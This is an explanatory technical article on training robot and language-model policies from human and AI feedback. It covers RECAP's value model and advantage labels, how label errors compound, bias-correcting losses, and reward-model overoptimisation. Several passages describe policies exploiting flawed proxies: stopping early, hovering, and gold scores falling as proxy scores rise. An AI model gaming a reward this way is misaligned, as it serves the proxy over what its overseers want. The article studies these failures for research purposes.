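The policy is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a large network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs arm movements. Amin and colleagues train it with a method they call RECAP. Training starts with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations in which people remotely control many kinds of robot, and continues with demonstrations of one target task, such as making espresso.

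Then the robot practises, sometimes alone and sometimes with an expert watching, who takes over after a mistake to show how to recover. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

The value model, a fairly small VLM, trains on these marks. It takes the current images and predicts the total reward from that moment to the end of the attempt. The reward is −1 for every step except the last, which earns 0 after a success and −C after a failure, where C is a large constant. A high value therefore means the robot will probably succeed soon.

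RECAP uses these predictions to calculate the advantage of each action, which is how much better the next 50 steps (one second) went than the value model expected:

A = (sum of the next 50 rewards) + V(50 steps later) − V(now).

An action gets the text label "Advantage: positive" if its advantage exceeds a threshold, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. On most tasks the researchers set the threshold so that about 40% of the practice data gets the positive label. An expert's corrections always get the positive label, whatever the value model predicts.

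The policy then learns to imitate all the recorded actions, good and bad, with the label as part of its input. When the robot later does the task, the input always contains the positive label. Since the policy only imitates actions that a person or an earlier policy has tried, it is probably less able to exploit the value model's errors than a policy that searches freely for high scores.

### From one mark to a signal for every second

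Suppose a robot opens a drawer in 320 steps, a person marks the attempt as a success, and C is 1,000. The training target for each step is the reward still to come, which is −320 at the start and −220 after two seconds. If the person had marked the attempt as a failure, every target would be 1,000 lower.

Within one attempt, these targets just count down the time. The value model learns which moments matter by averaging over many attempts that look alike. If p is the share of such attempts that succeed and m is the number of steps left (assumed equal for successes and failures), it should predict

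V = −m − (1 − p) × C.

The table shows what a well-trained value model might predict for this attempt.

| Time | Situation | p | m | Value | Advantage over the next second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Arm at rest | 80% | 300 | −500 | 0 |
| 1 s | Gripper at the handle | 80% | 250 | −450 | −300 |
| 2 s | Handle held by one fingertip | 50% | 200 | −700 | +370 |
| 3 s | Firm grip | 90% | 180 | −280 | +60 |
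| 4 s | Drawer half open | 95% | 120 | −170 | |

The attempt succeeded, but the fumble after the first second has an advantage of −300. With a threshold of 50, RECAP would label the fumble negative and both the new grip and the pull positive. Substituting the formula for V into the formula for A gives an advantage equal to C times the change in the chance of success, plus the number of steps saved compared with the model's prediction.

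Physical Intelligence's announcement of π*0.6 (2025) gives a similar example from the espresso task. A robot that picks up the portafilter (the handled filter holder) at a bad angle may struggle to insert it much later. Copying or avoiding the insertion movements would not correct the mistake, which was the grasp.

The value model can only detect such a mistake if it looks different on camera and has led to enough failures. In *DistAL*, O'Mahoney and Havoutis (2026) call this way of assigning credit noisy and indirect. They added a reward for staying close to familiar images and compared policies on simulated benchmarks. Average success was 75.1% before practice, 77.2% with a RECAP-style reward and 78.4% with theirs. With the RECAP-style reward, success rose from 41.5% to 61.9% when the camera moved, but fell from 77.8% to 64.0% when the layout of objects changed.

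### What the company's robots achieved

All of RECAP's main tests used physical two-armed robots. Throughput is the number of successes per hour, so it depends on both speed and reliability.

| Task | Practice attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 300 without corrections in each of two rounds | Throughput up 50%, success above 90% |
| Fold varied laundry (tested on a button-up shirt) | 450 without corrections, 287 with | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
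| Make a double espresso | 414 without, 429 with | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Assemble boxes | 600 without and 360 with, in each of two rounds | Throughput doubled after first dropping |
| Fold a T-shirt with the collar up | About 1,000 without, 658 with | 97% success |

The baseline for the first four tasks was a policy that had learned from demonstrations but not from practice. Final success rates were near or above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. The company also ran the espresso robot for 13 hours. It announced that espresso success more than doubled, which is hard to reconcile with the paper. If the success rate more than doubled to over 90%, failures fell at least fivefold.

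The T-shirt and shorts task is the clearest evidence that success marks can improve a policy without corrections. The collar test is weaker evidence because the main text reports that it used no corrections, but the appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for it.

Amin and colleagues also trained policies on the same practice data using two standard algorithms instead of the positive and negative labels. Both algorithms led to far lower throughput. This shows that the labels are a good way to use the value model, but it doesn't measure the value model's accuracy.

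*RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026), a later method from the same company, left the VLA unchanged and trained a small network to adjust its movements during the hardest part of a task. People still marked success, gave corrections and decided when the small network should take over. Success at driving in a tiny screw rose from 20% to 65%. Half of the attempts to plug in an Ethernet cable were faster than any human demonstration. The researchers name the amount of human work as a limitation.

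### Attempts to reproduce the gains

RECAP's official code and trained models were not available when *RePO-VLA* (2026) was submitted, so other groups have had to rebuild the method. Results with these versions are mixed and depend heavily on the value model. *ViVa* (2026) compared two value models on three real tasks, including folding shirts and packing boxes. Success averaged 63.3% with a VLM and 80.0% with a model based on video generation, compared with 40.0% for imitation alone.

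A value model can also fit its training attempts too closely. If it memorises an attempt, its prediction at each moment equals the reward that followed, so the formula for A gives zero at every step and the labels carry no information. *SimPT* (2026) avoids this by scoring each attempt with a value model that didn't train on it, and by smoothing the predictions. On a real cable-insertion task, this raised success from 18 to 24 out of 25. The new policy solved every case the old one had solved, plus six more. If the two policies were equally good, all six differences would favour the same one only about 3% of the time.

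Kripner and Straka (2026), in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, found the same memorisation when they trained an arm to move a chess king. After they switched to a smaller value model, 1,000 simulated trials per policy still showed no measurable improvement over imitating demonstrations. The label did affect the policy, which succeeded 30% of the time with the positive label and 24% with the negative one. Their version of RECAP left out human corrections and did not use advantage labels in the first stage of training.

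One could skip the value model and label every action in an attempt with that attempt's success mark. In *LEAF* (2026), this lowered the number of unseen versions of its training tasks that a policy solved within three tries from 7 to 2 out of 31. Most actions in a failed attempt are fine, so labelling them all as failures may teach the policy to avoid useful behaviour. But Kripner and Straka's policies did no worse with such labels than without them.

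### How a wrong mark spreads

The time limit for an espresso is 200 seconds, or 10,000 steps. If a person marks a failed attempt of that length as a success, all 10,000 training targets rise by C. The labels are affected less, because the value model averages over similar moments. Suppose that 20 attempts include the fingertip grasp from the example and 100 include the gripper reaching the handle. One wrong success mark raises the estimated chance of success by 5 percentage points at the fingertip grasp and by 1 point when the gripper reaches the handle. The advantage of the fumble rises from −300 to −260, and its label stays negative.

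A wrong success mark has more effect on the last second of an attempt, where the standard calculation uses the mark itself because there is no later prediction. Suppose the robot is stuck at a value of −700 one second before the end and the person marks a success. The advantage is then −50 + 0 + 700 = 650, so RECAP labels the robot's last, useless movements as clearly positive.

If a fraction e of the marks are wrong at random, the value model learns a success probability of e + (1 − 2e)p instead of p, as with flipped preference labels. A 10% error rate shrinks the fumble's advantage from −300 to −240. The part of the advantage that comes from saved time doesn't shrink, so random errors make speed count for more relative to success.

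Systematic errors are worse. Suppose the task is to close a drawer, and people always mark a drawer that is still a centimetre open as closed. The value model then scores stopping early as a faster success. If stopping early saves 40 steps, its advantage is +40, and RECAP trains the policy to stop early if the threshold is low enough. More data would not correct this, just as it would not correct biased preference labels.

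### What a correction can repair

Suppose an expert takes over and pushes the drawer fully shut. The value model would score the extra push at about −40, because it appears to waste time. RECAP labels it positive anyway, so the policy still gets some examples of the right behaviour despite the wrong marks. But the autonomous attempts that stopped early also keep their positive labels, and the policy learns from both.

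This only helps if the expert sees the problem. An expert who believes the drawer is closed will neither mark a failure nor take over, so corrections protect better against one person's slip than against an error everyone makes. RECAP also has no filter for bad corrections. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality, and *BEE* (2026) adds that corrections may be consistent in some directions of movement and variable in others.

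A correction can also hide the mistake that made it necessary. If experts rescue half of the attempts that would have failed, the recorded risk of failure halves at every moment, and the fumble's advantage changes from −300 to −150. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) warn about this problem in their system, HIL-SERL. They advise against repeatedly giving long corrections that end in success, because these inflate the value estimates and can make training unstable.

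HIL-SERL also relies on corrections, but a learned classifier replaces the human success mark. For each task, the researchers train the classifier on about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure. It is usually more than 95% accurate, but it classifies many images per attempt. If it mislabeled 1% of failure images as successes, independently each time, a failed attempt with 100 images would have a 63% chance of earning a reward. The researchers therefore collect extra examples of its mistakes when necessary.

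Physical robots trained with HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test trials on each of 12 tasks, mostly after one to two and a half hours of training. For one of these tasks, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower, the researchers gave demonstrations instead of corrections. Robots trained without corrections, but with 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 to 30, succeeded in 48% of trials at inserting a memory card and 0% at assembling a car dashboard. Policies that imitated demonstrations and a similar number of corrections, without a reward, succeeded in 29% and 41% of trials on the same two tasks. But in Xu and colleagues' tests, HIL-SERL failed to learn the Ethernet task, which gives a single reward after hundreds of steps.

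### Tests that the RECAP paper lacks

Amin and colleagues didn't train policies with deliberately wrong success marks, so it's unknown how much a given error rate would harm performance. The safeguard in *SimPT*, which scores each attempt with a value model that wasn't trained on it, also wouldn't correct marks that people consistently get wrong. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026) use the same safeguard in *PAVE* and point out that it stops a value model from fitting the attempt it scores but doesn't prevent bias.

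The RECAP paper also doesn't compare training with and without corrections on the same task. *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation* (2026) makes this comparison on real robots, with a different algorithm. Success averaged 71.3% with practice alone, 66.3% with imitation of corrections and 83.8% with practice and corrections together. This suggests practice and corrections complement each other, though it doesn't show whether corrections make up for wrong marks.

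The paper also does not report how often two people would give an attempt the same mark. This omission is common. In *Rollout then Recycle* (2026), for example, a collection of 3,718 real-robot attempts, each label is one operator's judgement. Amin and colleagues also used human marks to calculate the success rates they report. If people overlook the same fault during training and testing, the robot can learn the fault while its measured success rate rises.

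## Do human and AI errors compound?

Whether human and AI errors compound depends on how researchers combine the two sources of feedback. Suppose people pick the wrong clip in 20% of pairs and an AI model picks the wrong one in 10%. The table shows what share of the final labels would be wrong.

| Arrangement | Wrong labels |
|---|---|
| People label half of the pairs, the AI labels the rest | 15% |
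| The AI copies human labels and adds independent errors | 26% |
| Keep only pairs on which both agree, errors independent | 2.7% |
| Keep only pairs on which both agree, people make every AI error too | 11.1% |

Pooling averages the errors. Whatever the split, the rate stays between 10% and 20%.

Human and AI errors compound when the AI gets its labels from people. Suppose people mislabel 20% of pairs, and the AI copies their labels but reverses a random 10% of them. The AI then keeps nine tenths of the human mistakes (18% of all pairs) and reverses a tenth of the correct labels (8%), so 26% of its labels are wrong. This is slightly less than 30%, the sum of the two error rates, because some reversals correct human mistakes.

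That calculation assumes that the AI reproduces every human mistake. A model trained on many labels tends to average out random mistakes, as the earlier label-flip formula implies, and to copy mainly the recurring ones. If half of people's mistakes were random and averaged out completely, the AI would inherit a 10% error rate, and its own errors would raise that to 18%. The AI could then be slightly more accurate than the people who labelled its training data, but it would make their systematic errors more consistently than they do. RoboReward and RECAP's value model both learn from human judgements in this way.

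Keeping only the pairs on which the AI and people agree works well if their errors are independent. Both are then right on 72% of pairs and both wrong on 2%, so only 2 of every 74 remaining labels are wrong, though 26% of the pairs are lost. If people also make every error the AI makes, both are right on 80% and both wrong on 10%, so 10 of every 90 remaining labels are wrong. This error rate is higher than the AI's alone, because the filter removes only pairs the AI labelled correctly.

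### Why more agreement can mean more error

Let s be the share of all pairs on which people and the AI are both wrong. With the error rates above, they agree on 0.7 + 2s of the pairs, and the error rate among those pairs is

s / (0.7 + 2s).

As s, the share of pairs that both the human and the AI label wrongly, rises from 2% to 10%, agreement rises from 74% to 90% and the error rate among the agreed pairs about quadruples. A researcher who knew only the agreement rates would probably prefer the case with 10%.

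Adding more judges doesn't necessarily make a label more reliable. In this example, a human label has an 80% chance of being right. If an AI with independent errors agrees with it, the chance rises to 97.3%, and if a second independent AI, as accurate as the first, also agrees, it rises to 99.7%. But if the AI makes only errors that people also make, its agreement raises the chance to just 88.9%, and agreement from more copies of the same AI doesn't raise it further.

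Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that a method that treats judges as independent when they share a bias can assign arbitrarily high confidence to a wrong label. In their example, the worse of two chatbot responses is longer. One judge labels the longer response as better, and the judges that check this label approve it because they also favor long responses.

Their system considers two explanations, that the label is right or that it is wrong and the judges share a bias. It can also request a fresh label instead of checking the existing one again, and they show that under some conditions a fresh label can distinguish between explanations when further checks can't. When shared bias made checks unreliable, the system reduced the expected total penalty for errors and checking by a modest average of 4.65%, compared with a method that tracked the two possibilities separately.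 Tracking both explanations carefully can keep a researcher from becoming overconfident, but it can't replace a judge without the bias.

### An error that overall accuracy hides

As with the false grasp, high average accuracy can hide a serious failure. Suppose the AI is right on 95% of nine-tenths of the pairs but wrong on 90% of the remaining tenth, which are all of one kind, such as pairs in which a gripper hovers in front of a drawer handle. Its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 10% = 86.5%, which is higher than the 80% accuracy of people who are wrong on 20% of every kind of pair.

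Now let the AI supply 80% of the labels and people the remaining 20%. The share of correct labels is

- 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92% on the ordinary pairs, and
- 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 80% = 24% on the hovering pairs.

Overall, 85.2% of the pooled labels are correct, compared with 80% for people alone. But a reward model trained on the pool learns to score hovering above opening the drawer, because 76% of the labels comparing the two favour hovering. Human labels alone would have taught the right order, though with more noise. Because hovering earns more reward, a policy trained on the pooled reward tends to hover more often. The robot can end up hovering much of the time, even though these comparisons made up only a tenth of the labels.

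In this example, training on the pooled labels produces the right order only if the AI supplies less than 43% of the labels on hovering pairs. That limit depends on the error rates for this kind of pair, which researchers don't usually measure separately.

An agreement filter doesn't solve the problem either. If people's errors are independent of the AI's within each group, the filter lowers the overall error rate to 3.8%, but 69% of the labels on the remaining hovering pairs are still wrong. ROVED reports a similar failure when filtering without an oracle.

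However, people and the AI would agree on 77% of ordinary pairs but only 26% of hovering pairs, so calculating agreement separately for different kinds of behaviour would expose this failure. This would work only if someone thought to group the hovering clips together and people didn't make the same mistake as the AI.

### Subtracting the AI's bias

Researchers can combine human and AI labels by using the human ones to measure how the AI ones differ. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models. It builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference labels without a separate reward model, much as PLARE does for robots.

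The correction needs a large set of pairs with AI labels and a smaller set with human labels. The AI also labels the smaller set, so every pair there has two labels. Write ℓ(label) for the loss that a label gives the current policy. The corrected loss is

average of ℓ(AI label) over the AI-labelled pairs − average of w × [ℓ(AI label) − ℓ(human label)] over the human-labelled pairs.

The first term corresponds to ordinary training on AI labels. The second estimates the error in that training that comes from using AI labels instead of human ones. The weight w adjusts for differences between the two sets of pairs by counting a human-labelled pair more heavily if it resembles the pairs that only the AI labelled.

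For the hovering pairs, the AI's labels favour the right clip 10% of the time and people's labels 80%. The measured difference is −70 percentage points, and subtracting it from the AI's 10% gives 80%. The policy therefore learns from the corrected loss that opening the drawer is better.

On the hovering pairs, the human labels alone would also have given 80%, and the AI labels add only noise. With 100 human labels, the standard error of the corrected share would be 5 percentage points, compared with 4 for the human labels alone. The correction helps on pairs where the AI and people usually agree. There, the difference between their labels is mostly zero, so a few human labels are enough to estimate it, and the many AI labels provide the rest of the estimate. In Xia and colleagues' error bound, the part that depends on the number of human labels shrinks as disagreement becomes rarer.

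Two of the method's requirements would be hard to meet when training a robot. The human-labelled pairs must cover everything in the AI-labelled pairs, since no weight can make up for behaviour that people never saw. A robot that learns a new behaviour late in training would break this requirement unless people kept labelling. The theory also assumes that people label pairs independently, but ROVED deliberately chooses pairs that the AI probably got wrong and sends those to its oracle. A difference measured on those pairs would overstate the AI's errors elsewhere. Xia and colleagues leave both adaptive data collection and long-horizon reinforcement learning to future work.

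### How the correction compared with simple mixing

Xia and colleagues tested their method on three writing tasks: continuing film reviews in a positive tone, summarising posts and replying in a dialogue. They built a bias into each AI judge. One favoured whichever review was listed first, another favoured longer summaries, and the third favoured replies to which its own model assigned a high probability. These judges agreed with the target labels only 63% to 67% of the time, so they were much worse than the AI in the examples above.

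A separate reward model supplied the "human" labels for the film reviews, and Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied them for the other tasks, so none came directly from people. By default, these cleaner labels made up 20% of the total. The table compares DPO on the mixed labels with the corrected version and with DPO on only clean labels. Each figure shows how often the judge preferred the trained policy's text to a comparison text.

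| Task and final judge | Mixed labels | Corrected | All labels clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, reward model | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Summaries, GPT-6 Luna | 71.9% | 74.1% | 77.2% |
| Dialogue, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |
| Dialogue, GPT-6 Luna | 53.8% | 55.4% | 58.9% |

In every row, the correction did better than mixing and closed 29% to 55% of the gap to clean labels. The dialogue results are less certain, with a margin of error of 1.9 percentage points on each figure. Each figure also comes from a single trained policy, so none of the margins include variation between training runs.

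The amount of clean data each method needs matters more in practice. On the summaries, with Haiku as the judge, the corrected method reached 73.4% when a tenth of the labels were clean, while simple mixing reached 72.5% with three times as many clean labels. If real human labels behaved the same way, the correction would reduce the number needed by about two thirds.

However, the main comparisons don't include a policy trained only on the clean fifth of the labels. They show that the correction is a better way to use biased AI labels than mixing them in, but not that using the AI labels is better than leaving them out.

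DIPO, a second version of the correction, was less reliable. It estimates how often people would prefer the new policy's responses to the starting policy's, then corrects that estimate. With 30% clean labels and GPT-6 Luna as the judge, DIPO won 63.5% of summary comparisons, compared with 68.8% for simple mixing.

A variant of DIPO that gives the clean labels extra weight beat mixing in every test. But it also halves the effective KL penalty, which may explain part of the gain.

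### The correction leaves human bias in place

On average, the AI's part of the corrected loss cancels out, leaving the loss on human labels. The method therefore moves the result towards what people would have chosen, whether or not they were right. In the hovering example, the corrected share is 80% because people err on a fifth of the pairs. If people were wrong on 90% of the hovering pairs, as the AI is, the measured difference would be zero and the correction would leave the order reversed.

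The experiments show signs that human and AI errors compound. Moving from mixed to clean labels raised the summary win rate by 9.8 percentage points when Haiku, the source of the clean labels, was also the judge, but by only 5.2 points when GPT-6 Luna was the judge. The policy probably learned some preferences specific to Haiku.

The same idea has a longer history in statistics, where researchers call a general form of it prediction-powered inference. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) applies it to studies that use AI scores as data. Many such studies report high agreement between the AI and a few human raters, then analyse the AI's scores without correction. In Arawjo's simulations, for many measures of agreement, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". One likely reason is that a small, consistent bias stands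 out more when the scores contain little random noise.

Arawjo also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that AI scores are worth using with a correction when the squared correlation between human and AI scores is at least 0.4, and that the AI is too poor to use when it is below 0.2. In the opening example, with each answer equally common, the squared correlation is 0.23 if the errors are independent and 0.64 if people also make every error the AI makes. By this rule, then, the AI is more useful when it shares people's mistakes. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict human judgements, but not if the aim is to find out whether the drawer is open.

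### Choosing who labels which pair

Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Preferences*, decide in advance which pairs need a human label. Their system, HyPER, learns from 10,000 pairs of text responses that have both human and AI labels. It predicts how well a reward model would perform after training on any combination of the two kinds of label, then chooses the combination with the highest predicted performance.

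Reward models trained on HyPER's mix of human and AI labels did 7% to 13% better on RewardBench than models trained on either kind alone. RewardBench tests whether a reward model gives the higher score to the better of two responses. The gain was 2% to 3% on other benchmarks, where the reward models were used to pick the best of several responses. Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns.

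These results show that a mixture of human and AI feedback can be better than either source alone. Pooling the two at random gives an error rate between theirs, but a good router sends each pair to the source that judges it better. The router learns which source is better from a chosen benchmark, however, so its training doesn't correct errors in that benchmark's labels.

The larger gain on RewardBench also warrants some caution. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, compared 31 open reward models and found that raising a RewardBench score from about 80 to above 90 didn't consistently improve scores on newer tests.

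Liu and colleagues' own project combined human and AI labels on a much larger scale. People verified a small set of text comparisons, and AI models labelled more pairs using similar human-verified pairs as examples. Trained reward models then filtered tens of millions of existing labels. To compare several labelling methods, Liu and colleagues relabelled the human-verified pairs with each one and measured agreement with the original labels.

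| Labelling method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-verified examples | 93% | 84% |

On objective pairs, the combined methods did clearly better than either people or the AI alone. If the AI had also been wrong on every pair that people got wrong, choosing between their answers could not have beaten people's 81%. So the AI was probably right on some pairs that people got wrong, although better instructions or search tools could also explain part of the gain.

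The comparison favours methods that involve AI, though. The original annotators could consult AI models and search engines, and AI models had already checked many of the objective pairs for them. Any AI error they accepted counts as correct in the table, so people working without AI tools would lose points for disagreeing with it.

A check of the filtering stage gives better evidence about shared errors. People reviewed the labels that different reward models kept, and agreed with 69% and 72% of those kept by two older models from the same series. Using the two models together gave 71%, no better than the stronger one alone. If the models' errors were independent, the labels on which both agreed should have been noticeably more reliable.

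A reward model trained on human-verified labels did much better, at 84% agreement. Combining it with one trained mostly on AI labels, which scored 78% alone, raised agreement to 86%. When this combination reversed an original label, people agreed with the reversal 92% of the time.

Reversing labels helped much only when people had guided the filtering. After eight rounds, filtering with human guidance gave an average benchmark score of 79.0, and adding the reversed labels raised it to 83.0. Without human guidance, adding them raised the score from 74.2 to 74.5.

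### How far human and AI errors coincide

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, compared AI and human judgments of whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini was factually accurate. An AI model with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time, individual crowdworkers 75.1%, and the majority view of about five crowdworkers 80.6%.

If five people each had an independent 75.1% chance of being right on every sentence, their majority would be right about 90% of the time. Voting helped only a little, so the crowdworkers evidently shared many errors, probably because some sentences were hard for everyone.

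The researchers then used human answers only where the AI's confidence was low. They measured confidence by running the AI 50 times on each sentence and taking the share of runs that gave the same answer. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using the human answers for those sentences and the AI's answers for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%.

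These figures imply that on the other 1,638 sentences the AI was right about 92% of the time and people about 82%. People were also less accurate on the sentences that were difficult for the AI, but their accuracy fell by 11 percentage points while the AI's fell by 32. The errors overlapped only in part. If people had been as accurate on these difficult sentences as they were overall, the combination would have reached about 90.6% accuracy.

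About 125 of the AI's 236 errors were on sentences it was confident about, so people never saw them, as with an embedding model's consistent errors in ROVED. The answers counted as correct in this experiment also came from human raters, though more careful ones, so any mistake they shared with both the crowd and the AI would go undetected.

AI judges seem to agree with each other more than with human labels. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports this pattern in a comparison of large language models with cheaper, specialised models that grade text against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one specialised model's confident errors, and passing cases from one judge to another brought only small gains. Some of these "errors" may reflect unstated conventions among the human graders, which none of the AI judges had access to.

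This suggests that, in robot training, a VLM is a weaker check on an embedding model than a person would be. It isn't proof, because judgments of text and judgments of images can fail for different reasons.

### People who see the AI's answer first

All the calculations that treat errors as independent assume that people judge without knowing what the AI chose. But many labelling systems show people the AI's answer to save time, as RoboReward's did when annotators verified its test set.

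In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables of company emissions. The researchers had written the answers themselves so that they could control the errors. People caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers and about 77% of numbers from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they could see only by applying the task's definitions.

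People rejected fewer answers if they had to enter the right number after each rejection. Those with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics. A bonus for accuracy made no clear difference, and neither did showing people three wrong answers at the start, which might have made them more careful.

The experiment had no group that worked without AI answers, so it can't show how many of the missed errors people would have made anyway.

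*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) includes such a group in its design for a text-labelling study, alongside groups that see AI suggestions in three different formats.

Jain and colleagues compared people with and without help from an AI. People relied too much on the AI when they could see its explanation, confidence and verdict. Showing only the search results and quoted evidence worked better, and combining this kind of help with the AI's confident answers raised overall accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. As people gained practice, however, the evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading kinds of help began to do harm.

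Such influence could make an agreement filter let through more errors. If people who see the AI's labels miss 69% of its errors, as Beck and colleagues' participants did with errors of definition, and still mislabel 20% of all pairs, the person and the AI are both wrong on 6.9% of pairs instead of 2%. By the earlier formula, the error rate among the agreed pairs then rises from 2.7% to 8.2%. In robot training, an error of definition might concern whether a drawer open by two centimetres counts as open. Collecting the human label before showing the AI's answer would avoid this influence but save less time.

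### Robot experiments vary one error at a time

The experiments described above on combining and correcting labels all used text. No published robot experiment appears to vary human and AI errors separately and measure the resulting policy. ROVED combines two sources, but its oracle was almost certainly error-free.

Other robot experiments vary the error rate of one source. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) flips a scripted teacher's labels at random to imitate VLMs of different accuracy. The robot learned better with these labels than with only a reward for completing the task, even when many were wrong. When most labels were wrong, it did worse at first.

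The method's design probably explains this tolerance. It uses the labels to learn a score Φ for each situation, then adds γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation) to the task's own reward. In theory, this addition changes how quickly the robot learns but not which policy is best. Wrong labels can therefore misdirect the robot's exploration without changing the task. This protection requires a reliable signal that the task is complete, which robots often lack.

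*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human labels contradicted the benchmark's reward in 60% and 55% of pairs in two datasets for a simulated robot hand that handles a pen. Random slips alone shouldn't push the rate above 50%, so people may have been judging something that the reward doesn't measure. The paper treats the disagreement as noise and studies its effect by adding synthetic errors to labels for a four-legged robot. That test can't show what happens when people consistently want something other than what the reward measures.

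*TREND* (2025) considers labels from both people and VLMs, and reports that up to 40% of a VLM's labels can be wrong. However, its training loop uses labels from either people or a VLM, not both, and compensates for the errors with a few expert demonstrations. With VLM labels, this method raised success at opening a drawer by more than 40%.

The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run in simulation. One scripted teacher could stand in for people, with 20% of its labels wrong, and another for the AI, with 10% wrong. Researchers could keep both error rates fixed, vary the share of pairs that both teachers get wrong from none to 10%, and train a policy at each level of overlap. They would also need to vary which pairs both teachers get wrong, since errors on nearly equal clips do little harm.

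It is hard to guess from text tasks how much overlap between human and VLM errors to test. When the gripper blocks the camera, people and a VLM watching the same video lose the same information, so their errors could coincide more often than in fact-checking. A person standing beside the robot can look from another angle and would probably share fewer of the VLM's mistakes.

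## Overoptimisation as measured in language models

To observe overoptimisation, researchers must measure, at every stage of training, both the proxy reward and the result that people actually want. Measuring the second is expensive because people would have to judge new samples each time. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a large AI model's judgements in place of people's, much as robot experiments use a scripted teacher. Their experiments used only text.

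The researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, to define what counted as a good answer to a written instruction. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each small model and used the gold model to check whether the answers really improved.

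The experiments used two optimisation methods. In best-of-n selection, the language model generates n answers, and the small reward model picks the one it scores highest. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model itself through training. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

One of the test questions was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. A small reward model scored "A sponge" highest of 10 answers, and the gold model also scored it well (0.48). The small model's highest-scoring answer of 100 was about a tornado, which it scored 0.90 and the gold model scored −0.34. Its highest-scoring answer of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55. Gold scores are this erratic on single questions, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions.

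### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. For best-of-n selection, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 answers moves the policy by 5.9. The curves that fitted best were

- R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection, and
- R(d) = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

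The starting policy scores 0, and one unit is one standard deviation of the gold scores. The constant α describes how fast the score rises at first, and β describes how much the proxy's faults lower it. Both constants differ between the two methods.

Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak. For best-of-n selection, α − 2βd = 0, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) with a height of α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, α − β ln d − β = 0, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1) with a height of β × e^(α/β − 1).

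Suppose α is 0.6 and β is 0.1 for selection, and α is 0.5 and β is 0.2 for reinforcement learning. These values are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| KL divergence | d | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.90 (peak) | 0.84 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.90 (peak) |
| 100 | 10 | −4.00 | 0.39 |

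Selection peaks at about 22,000 answers per question, but about 150 answers already give 0.80. Reaching a KL divergence of 20 would take more than a billion answers, so selection is unlikely to go far past its peak in this example. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced.

The example also reproduces a real difference between the methods. Reinforcement learning reached a much larger KL divergence than selection for the same improvement, and also for the same damage. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how strongly two methods have optimised.

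The researchers chose the selection curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve is less secure because its slope is infinite at d = 0, which can't be right.

### Larger reward models, more labels and larger policies

Larger reward models gave higher peaks. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could keep α the same for every size of reward model and explain the differences by β, which fell steadily as the models grew.

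More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons helped, but training four times on the same 2,000 didn't.

A larger policy did not exploit the reward model faster, at least at the two sizes tested, which are small by current standards. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training. But their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both.

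Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K can raise the true reward by no more than

σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the spread of true rewards and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so they can't identify anything better than the best of those. The best of m random draws from a normal distribution lies at most about σ√(2 ln m) above the average.

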